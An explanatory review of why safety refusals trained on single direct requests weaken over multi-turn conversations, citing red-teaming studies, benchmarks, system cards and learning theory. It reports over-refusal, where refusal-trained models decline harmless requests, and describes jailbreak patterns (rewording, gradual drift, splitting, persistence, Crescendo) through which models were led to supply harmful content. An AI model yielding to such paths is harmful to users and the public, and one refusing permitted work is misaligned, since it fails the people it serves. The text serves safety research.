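# Why safety behavior learned on direct requests fails to transfer to oblique conversational paths

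## Direct requests, indirect paths and how refusal is trained

Developers train chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon or defrauding someone. This training works fairly well on a direct request, meaning a single message that openly asks for something the developer trained the model to refuse. It works less well on an oblique path, which is any route to the same harmful content that avoids asking for it outright.

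A typical case runs like this. A user asks how to make something dangerous, and the model declines. The user then asks about the history of the subject, picks out a point in the answer, asks for a little more on it, and carries on in that way. None of the later messages repeats the original request. Ten messages on, the model has supplied much of what it declined to give at the start. In *TAF-MED* (2026), a test built on conversations with users who said they meant to treat themselves, 61.4% of the conversations that opened with a safe reply turned unsafe within two more turns. (A turn is one user message and the model's reply.)

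The content hardly changes between a direct request and an indirect path. If a model can tell at the first message that certain instructions are harmful, we would expect it to stop before writing them at the tenth. It often doesn't, and the reason depends on what it learned in training.

### How a chat model reads a conversation

A chat model doesn't store the conversation between replies, so each time the user sends a message, the software around the model joins the whole conversation into one text, with markers that show where a user message ends and a reply begins. Engineers call this layout of markers a chat template. The model then continues the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the template for Meta's Llama 2, which *TuCo* (2025) reproduces, the developer's standing safety instructions and the user's request are in the same block of text.

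Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write the reply at turn $t$ as

$$r_t = \mathcal{M}(q_t \mid H_{t-1})$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $q_t$ the new message and $H_{t-1}$ every earlier message and reply. The same question can therefore get a refusal at the start of a conversation and an answer later on, because the model's input is no longer the same. A refusal also settles nothing for the turns that follow. It stays in the history as more text, next to whatever the model has conceded since, and Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, suggest that old concessions may make new ones likelier.

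### How developers train refusal

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. This stage does not specifically train the model to refuse harmful requests. Refusal training comes afterwards and uses fine-tuning, by example or by reward, to teach the model to decline them. Meta's report on *Llama 2* (2023) is old by now, but it describes the steps in unusual detail.

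Meta first had annotators write prompts that they thought might draw an unsafe answer, along with the safe answer the model should give. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to give that answer to that prompt. Meta computed the training loss only on the answer tokens, so the model learned to respond to such prompts, not to write them.

After a few thousand of these safety demonstrations, Meta switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators now wrote a prompt, compared the model's responses and picked the safest. Their choices trained a reward model, a second network that gives a score $r(x, y)$ to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. In its basic form, the quantity that this training makes small is

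$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If both responses score the same, the loss is about 0.69; if the chosen one leads by 3 points, it is about 0.05. Once the reward model ranks responses roughly as people do, it can stand in for them. The chat model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable.

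Direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known version of preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the chat model directly on preference pairs, pushing it towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. In a safety pair, the chosen answer is usually a refusal and the rejected one a harmful reply.

Training a model only on refusals makes it useless as an assistant. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) fine-tuned models this way, and three of them were refusing more than 80% of harmless requests within ten training steps, and two more within thirty. Developers therefore mix in harmless requests with ordinary answers, and the mixture largely determines which requests the model refuses. Declining a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one, is called over-refusal. For example, Meta's test for over-refusal included a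 request for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack".

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained the model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political persuasion. Refusals on that topic rose from 9% to 85%, but over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, rose from 2% to 74%. Training on matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests cut over-refusal from 33% to 4% on pairs held back for testing, while refusal of the harmful requests fell only from 92% to 88%.

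All of this trains the model to decide whether to refuse a request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI moved away from that approach for GPT-5. The training reward multiplies a score for the answer's helpfulness by a score for its safety, so a plainly unsafe answer gets zero reward even if the question looked innocent.

### What the training examples look like

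Open datasets for refusal training consist mostly of single messages, each paired with a refusal or an answer. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) assembled 333,963 annotated question-and-answer pairs. They took the questions from records of people trying to draw harmful replies out of a model (red-teaming dialogues), including a set released by Anthropic. They kept only the opening question of each dialogue, about 14 words on average, and left out any pressure the person applied afterward. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), which compares ways of training refusal, still draws the 4,000 safety prompts for its experiments from *BeaverTails*.

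Other collections look similar. The training set of *WildGuard* (2024) contains 48,783 standalone prompts and 37,976 prompts paired with a response. It was designed to train a moderation tool, but *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) used 2,500 of its harmful prompts as seeds for safety data in 44 languages. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published up to December 2024 and found only six that offered good conversations to train on, and very few that recorded people using models naturally.

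Some models, however, were trained on refusals in the middle of a conversation. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic had crowdworkers hold whole conversations with its models. Red-teamers picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn, so the dialogue moved steadily towards harm, and a typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. The *Llama 2* report lists an average of 3.0 turns per dialogue for Anthropic's comparisons and 3.9 for Meta's own, against 1.6 for all the preference data that Meta counted. What the leading developers train on today is mostly not public. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) describes two prominent public recipes, for the models Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, as made up mainly of single-turn data. That description covers all the data in the recipes, not just safety data.

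Long or roundabout conversations thus create a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it later receives. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) made an early version of this point in *Jailbroken*, arguing that pretraining covers a much wider range of inputs than safety training, so a model can follow kinds of requests it was never trained to refuse.

### Four kinds of oblique path

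Rewording needs only a single message. Yuan and colleagues describe two messages that asked o3, a refusal-trained OpenAI model, for exactly the same technical information. o3 answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspect. Translation is a borderline case, since the translated message still asks openly, but it can work in the same way. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct gave harmful answers to none of 200 English prompts but to 13.7% of the versions in other languages.

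In gradual drift, each message goes a little further than the last and often builds on something in the model's reply, so it is hard to tell at which message the conversation became harmful.

Splitting divides a harmful goal into parts that are harmless on their own. The user collects the answers and combines them. Only the combined result is harmful, so someone who checks each reply separately may never notice the harm.

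Persistence means continuing to push after a refusal, by repeating the demand or offering new reasons for it. Salmani and Lewis automated this by having a second copy of the tested model play a user who pursued one harmful aim for up to 51 replies.

Studies often mix these paths. The simulated user in that experiment was instructed to persist, but as the conversations went on, a safety classifier generally rated more of its messages as safe. Salmani and Lewis caution that such messages may still pursue the aim through indirect wording. If so, the simulated user had partly shifted from persistence to indirection. The five attack methods that Zhang and colleagues compare also combine planned sequences of messages with rewriting after a failure. The success rate in such a study reflects the combination, and separating the effect of each part requires a more controlled experiment.

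### Measuring behavior and looking inside the model

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which a judge finds that the model gave the harmful content. If a test has 159 goals and the model gives the content for 53 of them, the rate is 33%. The judge is the person or model that decides whether a reply is harmful. A common choice is Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta that labels replies safe or unsafe. Zhang and colleagues got substantially different success rates when they gave the same conversations to different judges, and the rates also depended on how many retries an attacker was allowed. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

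Other experiments examine the model's internal workings. Chat models process text through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model represents each token as a list of numbers called its hidden state. Real models use lists of thousands of numbers, but in a toy model that uses two, the hidden state at the last word of a request might be (3, 1).

A direction is a line in the space of hidden states along which some property varies. The standard way to find one is a difference of means. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the hidden states for each group, and subtracted:

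$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{\mathbf{t} \in D_{\text{harmful}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(\mathbf{t}) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{\mathbf{t} \in D_{\text{harmless}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(\mathbf{t})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(\mathbf{t})$ is the hidden state at token position $i$ and layer $l$ when the model reads the text $\mathbf{t}$. If the toy model's averages were (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, the difference would be (2, 0), and only the first number would distinguish the two kinds of request.

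The subtraction yields one candidate for every layer and position, and Arditi and colleagues kept the one that best controlled refusal. Erasing it from the hidden states stopped 13 open chat models from refusing harmful instructions. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the benefits of yoga. These two effects define the refusal direction. The averages alone could not have shown that this direction controls refusal, because they were taken over harmful and harmless requests, and on direct requests harm and refusal nearly always occur together.

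The harmfulness direction separates harmful from harmless instructions. Researchers usually measure it at the last token of the instruction and measure the refusal direction at the template markers that follow. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions clearly differ in some layers, most of all in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states to test what information can be read from them. For example, a researcher might train a probe on the hidden states from a thousand requests labelled harmful or harmless, then test whether it classifies new requests correctly. If it does, the hidden states contain that information, but the model may not use it.

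Researchers often grade probes and other detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn harmful example gets a higher score than a randomly drawn harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. CIDER, one of the detectors compared in *Trust The Typical* (2026), reached an AUROC of 0.79 on a human-labeled test set, which means it scored the harmful example higher about four times in five.

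### Three views of the failure

On the wording view, refusal training teaches a model to react to surface cues, and an oblique path leaves those cues out. Surface cues are features of wording or format that accompany harm in the training data but are not what makes a request harmful. On the recognition view, the model represents the harm, but that representation is only weakly linked to refusal. On the conversation view, the model has learned a rule that holds only in short conversations and weakens as messages and replies accumulate.

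## How much safety is lost over a conversation

Most early work on getting harmful answers out of chat models dealt with single messages, and reports on conversations of several turns began to appear in 2024. In *Speak Out of Turn*, Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2024) divided each of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set, into a few milder questions, with a last turn that built on the earlier answers. GPT-4, as judge, rated 39% of the resulting conversations with GPT-4 and 81% of those with Google's Gemini Pro as harmful, though Llama Guard rated only 9% and 20% as harmful. Zhou and colleagues argue that the models behaved acceptably at nearly every turn, with early replies that were borderline at worst, and that the serious harm came when the last reply combined the earlier ones.

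That April, Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan described Crescendo, an attack that gradually steers a conversation toward harmful content. Salmani and Lewis note that the automated version succeeds on most tasks in fewer than five turns.

### Human red-teamers against defended models

By mid-2024, several research groups had built defenses that kept attack success rates near zero against automated single-message attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced human red-teamers attack four of these defenses, all versions of Meta's small Llama-3-8B-Instruct model. RR interferes with the model's hidden states when it starts to produce harmful content, and CYGNET, a closed commercial model, uses a related method. LAT trains the model to stay safe while an adversary disturbs its hidden states. DERTA trains it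 to switch to a refusal even partway through a harmful reply.

The red-teamers used an ordinary chat window and couldn't see inside the model. They worked on 240 goals from the test set HarmBench, and each person had up to 30 minutes per goal. If the first person got only part of the harmful content, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. An attempt counted as a success only if the red-teamer, a human reviewer and GPT-4o all agreed that the model had given the harmful content.

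Against RR, the red-teamers succeeded on 51.7% of the goals, while at least one of six automated single-turn attacks succeeded on 8.3%. For LAT the figures were 75.4% and 10.0%, and for DERTA 87.9% and 68.3%. Against CYGNET, the red-teamers succeeded on 70.4% of the goals. CYGNET's developers had reported 0% for automated attacks, but Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two numbers directly because the test settings may have differed.

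Successful attacks took an average of 13 to 17 minutes, depending on the defense. About 92% of the successes on HarmBench took more than one turn. Li and colleagues published 537 of the conversations, which contain 2,912 user messages, an average of about 5.4 per conversation.

The gap between 10% and 75% does not measure the effect of extra turns alone, because the comparison changed several things at once. The human attackers had more turns, but they could also notice what was working and change their approach, and up to three of them could try each goal. No group of red-teamers was limited to a single message, so we can't tell how much of their success came from the extra turns. Li and colleagues say that the results are not a one-to-one comparison and suggest the single-message test as future work.

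The red-teamers' written comments are more informative about what the defenses had learned. Several who attacked RR noticed that particular terms made it produce gibberish, and that they could get past it with different vocabulary. One complained that even a harmless question about what doctors do could make it break down this way. That is roughly what we would expect from a defense that reacts to wording. The comments also suggest that an early refusal can make later ones more likely in one model and have little lasting effect in another, even when both started as the same Llama model. Once LAT had refused, red-teamers found it very hard to get it to cooperate again, even on harmless questions, whereas they could persuade DERTA to cooperate after it refused.

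The human success rates include some failures to refuse direct requests. One red-teamer advised trying a direct request on DERTA before anything more roundabout, and others found that direct requests worked well on CYGNET.

### What happens over 51 replies

Red-teamers stop after getting the answer. In September 2026, Salmani and Lewis studied what happens if the conversation continues, using Llama Guard 4 to rate every reply, including those after the first unsafe one. They tested three open models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. A second copy of each model played the user and sought either specialized medical advice that a professional should give or information about building a weapon.

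They ran the experiment at two lengths. In the short version, both sides wrote two alternatives for every message and the conversation continued from each, which gave 2,048 complete paths by the sixth reply. Salmani and Lewis repeated this with ten random seeds for each model and goal. The number of paths doubles with every message, so they couldn't do the same for long conversations. There they ran 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and goal, up to the 51st reply. (They count messages instead of turns, so their "depth 11" is the sixth reply and their "depth 101" is the 51st.)

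| Model | Goal | Safe at first reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapon | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapon | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapon | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the loss comes early. On the medical goal, Llama-3.2-3B lost 57 percentage points between the first reply and the sixth, and another 21 over the next 45 replies. A test that stops after five or six turns would detect most of the loss in these models, but it would not show that they don't recover.

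These percentages describe single replies, so they understate how many conversations included an unsafe reply at some point. If 85% of Gemma's replies on the medical goal were unsafe at the 51st turn, at least 85% of those conversations included an unsafe reply. The share is probably higher, because some conversations may have had an unsafe reply earlier and a safe one at the 51st turn.

The replies kept getting less safe even as the simulated user's messages grew milder. After the first 30 to 40 messages, Llama Guard rated around half or more of the user's messages as safe for much of the remaining conversation. If each reply depended only on the message before it, milder messages should have produced safer replies.

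A likely reason is that the model's own concessions stay in the conversation history it reads. If it has answered the last several questions, another answer is a natural continuation. Salmani and Lewis also cite earlier findings that chat models tend to adopt a user's position and stick to it.

Measurement error is another possible explanation. The classifier may have rated the messages as milder than they were because it missed requests that were worded indirectly. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that seeing a whole adversarial conversation may make a judge more likely to call a reply unsafe. If so, the judge would have passed some late replies had it seen them alone.

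The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the length of the conversation, the number of repeated demands and the model's own past replies all grow together. It also had no comparison conversation that was equally long but harmless until the end. Salmani and Lewis used only two goals, with one opening prompt each, and one automatic judge. Because a copy of each model played the user, a more capable model also faced a more capable user, so the table doesn't reliably show which of the three is safest. The experiment does show that a model can score perfectly on its first reply and very badly later. All three models began at 100% on the weapon goal, and by the 51st reply fewer than half of their answers were safe.

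### Benchmarks with scripted conversations

Two 2026 benchmarks cover a much larger set of harmful goals, but their conversations are much shorter. Both script the user's messages in advance, so the messages don't adapt to the model's replies.

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,389 scripts of two to six turns, covering 2,665 distinct harmful goals. With one attempt per script and Llama Guard as the judge, the attack success rate was 68% for Llama-3.1-8B, 81% for Qwen3-8B and 83% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Two small commercial models were in the same range, at 68% for Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and 75% for GPT-4.1-mini. Other judges gave quite different figures.

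These rates are high partly by design. Song and colleagues trained models to write the scripts, tried them on a group of test models, kept the scripts that worked, and used those to train the next round of script-writing models. This selection makes the conversations useful for finding weaknesses, but we can't use them to estimate how often a typical roundabout conversation ends in harm.

The success rate depends heavily on the choice of scripts. Song and colleagues also ran four older collections on the same models. On GPT-4.1-mini, with the same judge and again one attempt each, the success rate was 1.9% for a collection called CoSafe, 40% for the conversations recorded by Li and colleagues' red-teamers, and 75% for MultiBreak. A model's failure rate in multi-turn conversations therefore means little unless the reader knows which conversations were used.

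The human red-teamers had written those messages while attacking versions of Llama 3, adjusting as they went. Song and colleagues replayed them against a different company's model, which the red-teamers had never seen, and they still worked 40% of the time. Live adaptation can't be the whole explanation for the red-teamers' success, since a good part of it remained when the messages were fixed.

*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on medical ethics in Japanese. Each model went through 2,345 three-turn conversations scripted around 67 guidelines from the Japan Medical Association. Two other models scored every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). The median score across all models fell from about 9.5 at the first turn to about 6.5 at the second and 5.5 at the third.

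The scores fall steeply within a very short conversation, but the scripted questions also become more harmful. In the example that Liu and colleagues print, the first question is a harmless academic one and only the third is openly harmful. A score of 9.5 at the first turn may therefore mean only that the model gave a harmless answer to a harmless question. The benchmark doesn't show how the models would have scored on the third question alone, so we can't tell how much of the drop, if any, the conversation caused.

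The differences between models are easier to interpret, since all 22 received the same scripts. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed above 9 at all three turns, and GPT-5 stayed between 8 and 9. Several models specialized for medicine were below 4 by the third turn. Specialization seems to be part of the reason. Liu and colleagues compared two medical models with the general models they were made from, and both medical versions were less safe, scoring 4.50 against 5.60 for the smaller pair and 4.85 against 6.40 for the larger. The low scores don't seem to come from testing in Japanese, because all six medical models retested in English did worse in English. Within each family of models, the larger ones were safer.

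So a decline isn't inevitable, at least over three turns. This result also makes it risky to generalize from the other experiments, since most public multi-turn studies use small or older models. Li and colleagues applied all their defenses to an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024. The largest model in Salmani and Lewis's experiment has 26 billion parameters. The best outside evidence on stronger models comes from the commercial systems in *JMedEthicBench*, which date from 2025.

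### What developers report about their own models

For more recent models, the main source is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe its testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, includes single-turn and multi-turn results for the same subjects. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production.

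For the multi-turn tests, Anthropic's policy experts wrote a description of a user, including the user's aims and tactics, and another Claude model played that part. A conversation passed only if the tested model behaved appropriately from beginning to end. Anthropic ran each test twice, once on the bare model and once with the system prompt from claude.ai, its consumer product. (A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation begins.)

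| Subject | Setting | Single-turn: harmless replies | Multi-turn: appropriate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | Bare model | 99.90% | 84% (± 6) |
| Child safety | claude.ai | 99.98% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm | Bare model | 99.30% | 60% (± 14) |
| Suicide and self-harm | claude.ai | 100% | 94% (± 7) |

The fall from 99.30% to 60% is large, but the two columns don't measure the same thing. The single-turn test asks whether one reply helped with the harm. The multi-turn test grades a whole conversation against a list of criteria written for that subject, and a single lapse is enough to fail it. A model can do badly on such a test without getting any worse as the conversation goes on. Suppose that every reply has a 95% chance of being appropriate, regardless of what came before. The chance that ten replies in a row are all appropriate is then

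$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

which happens to be the score in the table. Accumulated chance probably isn't the full story here, though. If each reply were as safe as the single-turn test suggests, at 99.3%, then ten replies would all be safe about 93% of the time, and it would take about 73 replies to bring the figure down to 60%. Either the model became less reliable during the conversations, or the multi-turn criteria are stricter, or both. Salmani and Lewis's percentages don't have this problem, because they compare single replies at different points.

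Anthropic's reviewers did see some loss of safety when they read the transcripts. The model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted. In some child-safety conversations, it recognized the risk but then accepted an academic or protective justification and gave more detail than it should have. Anthropic reports, however, that these lapses were not pervasive and that the model kept declining the most dangerous operational steps. The company lists the model's ability to sustain a judgment through a long conversation as an area for improvement.

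Adding a system prompt of about a page raised the model's self-harm score from 60% to 94% with no change to its weights. The bare model can therefore behave well over several turns, but it doesn't do so reliably unless something in its input prompts it to. A simpler possible explanation for the higher score is that the instructions happen to specify the same behavior that the graders look for.

Anthropic's recent models don't show much of a trend. On the bare-model self-harm test, five Claude models released in 2026 scored between 54% and 69%, with margins of error of 9 to 14 points, so the differences could easily be noise. Anthropic described Claude Opus 5's multi-turn behavior as in line with that of Opus 4.8. It found Claude Sonnet 5 comparable overall to Sonnet 4.6 but quicker to raise concerns about where a conversation was heading. That helps with gradual drift, where waiting for an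 openly harmful message may mean waiting too long. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) accompanied the November 9 release of a newer model than any of these.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as safer than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the risk "emerges from the broader context rather than an explicit request", which is close to the definition of an oblique path. This only ranks the two models, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's percentages.

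### Long conversations without an attacker

In all of these tests, someone or something is trying to get the model to misbehave, but most people who have long conversations with a chatbot aren't trying to do that. They may be lonely, ill or worried, and the conversation can still become harmful without anyone planning it.

Salmani and Lewis collect several reported cases. In one, an adolescent died by suicide after reportedly forming an attachment over several months to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with invented characters. A wrongful-death lawsuit filed in 2024 alleges that the chatbot failed to redirect talk of suicide and sometimes reinforced it. In another, a man in Belgium died by suicide after six weeks of intensive conversation with a chatbot called Eliza. In a third case often grouped with these, the National Eating Disorders Association in the United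 States withdrew its chatbot Tessa after users reported that it had recommended restricting calories. But Tessa followed written rules and didn't generate its own text, so its failure isn't evidence about refusal training.

Court filings and news reports show that the harmful replies in these cases came after weeks or months of conversation, not in response to an opening request. That is far beyond the three to ten turns that most multi-turn benchmarks cover. These sources can't establish that a chatbot caused a death, as Salmani and Lewis note. They also can't show how often such conversations go wrong, since nobody reports the ones that end well.

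In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long exchanges than in short ones. The company has access to far more real conversations than any outside researcher, so its view carries some weight.

Few measured rates exist for this kind of conversation. TAF-MED, whose users meant to treat themselves, is one of the closer attempts. Anthropic's self-harm test is another, although its simulated users try to steer the model.

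Refusal also doesn't suit many of these conversations, because a person in distress may never ask for anything a model should decline. The safe response is often to notice that something has changed since the conversation began, ask about it directly and point the person towards human help. Training on single requests paired with refusals gives a model little practice at this.

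## Why direct examples do not settle what a model learns

A model can get almost every test example right and still have learned the wrong rule. Researchers knew this from image classifiers well before they trained chat models to refuse. A network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scans, and to use the hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the term "shortcuts" for rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions.

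"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to sort pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the layout changed, because it had learned to sort by location. At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well, since they could be sorted by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). A person would pick shape, but a test set from the same source can't show which rule the network learned, because all three give the right answers there too.

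A network tends to learn the easiest rule that predicts the training labels. Geirhos and colleagues point out that once it has learned such a rule, the usual loss function does little to make it learn more. Additional data rarely helps if the same rule predicts the new labels too.

### Equal scores, different behavior

Two models trained the same way can learn different rules. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally on held-out data from the training source. Those models may behave very differently on data from other sources, and a choice as arbitrary as the random seed can determine which one the developer gets.

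One of their examples is an epidemic forecast. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at a rate of roughly $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day when $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$, and also when $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but forecasts that agree at this stage can differ by orders of magnitude at the peak.

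Language models trained on the same examples can generalize differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers then tested them on pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

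D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural failure, in which the wrong rule fits the training data best. For example, a classifier for skin cancer relied on the ink that doctors draw around suspicious spots. The ink reflected the doctors' own judgment, so the most accurate classifier on that data had to use it. Retraining with new random seeds helps tell the two apart, because we would expect a structural failure to give every copy the same defect, whereas underspecified training gives copies that vary.

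### A toy example of refusal

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful. Almost all the harmful prompts are openly worded, and a few harmless ones are worded similarly. The table compares two rules the model might learn, one based only on wording and the other on whether the request is harmful.

| Training prompts | Number | Wording rule | Harm rule |
|---|---|---|---|
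| Harmful, openly worded | 980 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmful, worded differently | 20 | Answers (error) | Refuses |
| Harmless, similar wording | 90 | Refuses (error) | Answers |
| Harmless, ordinary wording | 8,910 | Answers | Answers |

The wording rule makes 110 errors, or 1.1%. It refuses 98% of the harmful prompts and only 1% of the harmless ones, which most developers would consider a good result. Suppose that only 5% of harmful requests on oblique paths are openly worded. The wording rule would refuse only that 5%, while the harm rule would refuse all the harmful requests on those paths.

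The two rules disagree on only 110 of the 10,000 training prompts, so training does little to distinguish them. A large model could follow the wording rule and memorize those 110 prompts as exceptions, reaching zero training error without learning anything about harm. A test set of 500 prompts from the same source would contain only five or six that distinguish the rules. Adding 200 harmful prompts from oblique paths to the training data would distinguish them much better, because the wording rule's errors would rise from 110 to 300.

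So far, the examples leave open which rule the model learns, though they slightly favor the harm rule. But if annotators make a small labeling mistake and mark the 90 similar-sounding harmless prompts as ones to refuse, the wording rule makes 20 errors and the harm rule makes 90. Training then favors the wrong rule, so the failure is built into the training data.

Reinforcement learning may provide even less training signal. One common algorithm, group-relative policy optimization, samples several replies to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a model always follows the wording rule, all its replies to 9,890 of the prompts earn full reward and all its replies to the other 110 earn none. In both cases, no reply scores above its group's average, so the model can learn from those 110 prompts only if it sometimes departs from the rule.

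Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, saw something similar when they trained reasoning models for safety. The reward rose quickly over the first 40 steps, then stayed near its maximum. Over-refusal kept climbing until about step 100, after which the training signal dropped sharply. They conclude that the model learned to rely first on formatting and then on sensitive words, which left little pressure to learn what users intended. A high reward and a fading signal would also appear in a successful run, so the growing over-refusal is better evidence of a shortcut.

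The toy example shows only that a model can do well on direct requests with either a rule based on harm or one based on wording. It doesn't show which rule a real model learns. A chat model starts refusal training with a great deal of knowledge from pretraining, and it may already represent harm about as easily as wording. If so, the rule based on harm could be the simpler one.

### A bound on error in a new domain

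Learning theory has a general result on how badly a rule can do away from its training data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a case like a spam filter trained on one group's email and then used by someone else. Apart from a correction for estimating the middle term from samples, their bound is

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(\mathcal{D}_S, \mathcal{D}_T) + \lambda$$

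Here $h$ is the learned rule, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of rules that training could have produced. The rule's error is $\varepsilon_S(h)$ on the source domain, where it was trained, and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ on the target domain, where people use it.

The middle term measures how different the two sets of inputs are, as far as these rules are concerned:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(\mathcal{D}_S, \mathcal{D}_T) = 2 \sup_{h, h' \in \mathcal{H}} \big| \Pr_{\mathcal{D}_S}[h(x) \ne h'(x)] - \Pr_{\mathcal{D}_T}[h(x) \ne h'(x)] \big|$$

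It is twice the largest change between the domains in how often a pair of rules disagrees. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest total error that any single rule in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve on the two domains.

In the toy example, the source is the set of training prompts, the target is harmful requests on oblique paths, and $\mathcal{H}$ contains just the two rules. They disagree on 1.1% of the source and 95% of the target, so half the divergence is 0.939. The harm rule makes no errors anywhere, so $\lambda$ is 0. For the wording rule, the bound is

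$$0.011 + 0.939 + 0 = 0.95$$

which is exactly its error on the target. For the harm rule, the bound is $0 + 0.939 + 0 = 0.939$, although its real error is zero. The theory gives almost the same limit for a rule that fails 95% of the time and one that never fails. This isn't a flaw in the mathematics, since the bound is an upper limit and doesn't predict the actual error. But a developer who knows only the training error and how different the new inputs are can't tell which rule the model has learned.

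For large networks, the bound may be useless. The more rules $\mathcal{H}$ contains, the larger the divergence can be, and a modern model can easily distinguish a short direct request from a long conversation. If the divergence is near its maximum of 2, the bound allows an error of 100%.

Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ without knowing the right answers in the new domain, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes it as impossible to estimate. If $\lambda$ is large, no rule does well on both domains, so training on the source alone can't be expected to produce one. A filter that checks one message at a time has this problem when a user splits up a harmful goal, because each piece can look exactly like a harmless question.

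*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) replaces $\lambda$ with a term for how much the correct labels differ between the domains. A guarantee requires that difference to be small too, even if the inputs look alike. It may not be small in a conversation, because the same message can call for an answer after one history and a refusal after another.

### Errors that feed on themselves

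The bound assumes that the new inputs are fixed, but a chat model's replies become part of the conversation history and so affect its later inputs. Researchers have studied this kind of feedback for years in imitation learning, where a system learns to act by copying an expert. For example, recordings of a good driver contain few examples of a car near the edge of the track. If a program trained on them drifts there through a small mistake, it has learned little about how to steer from that position, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

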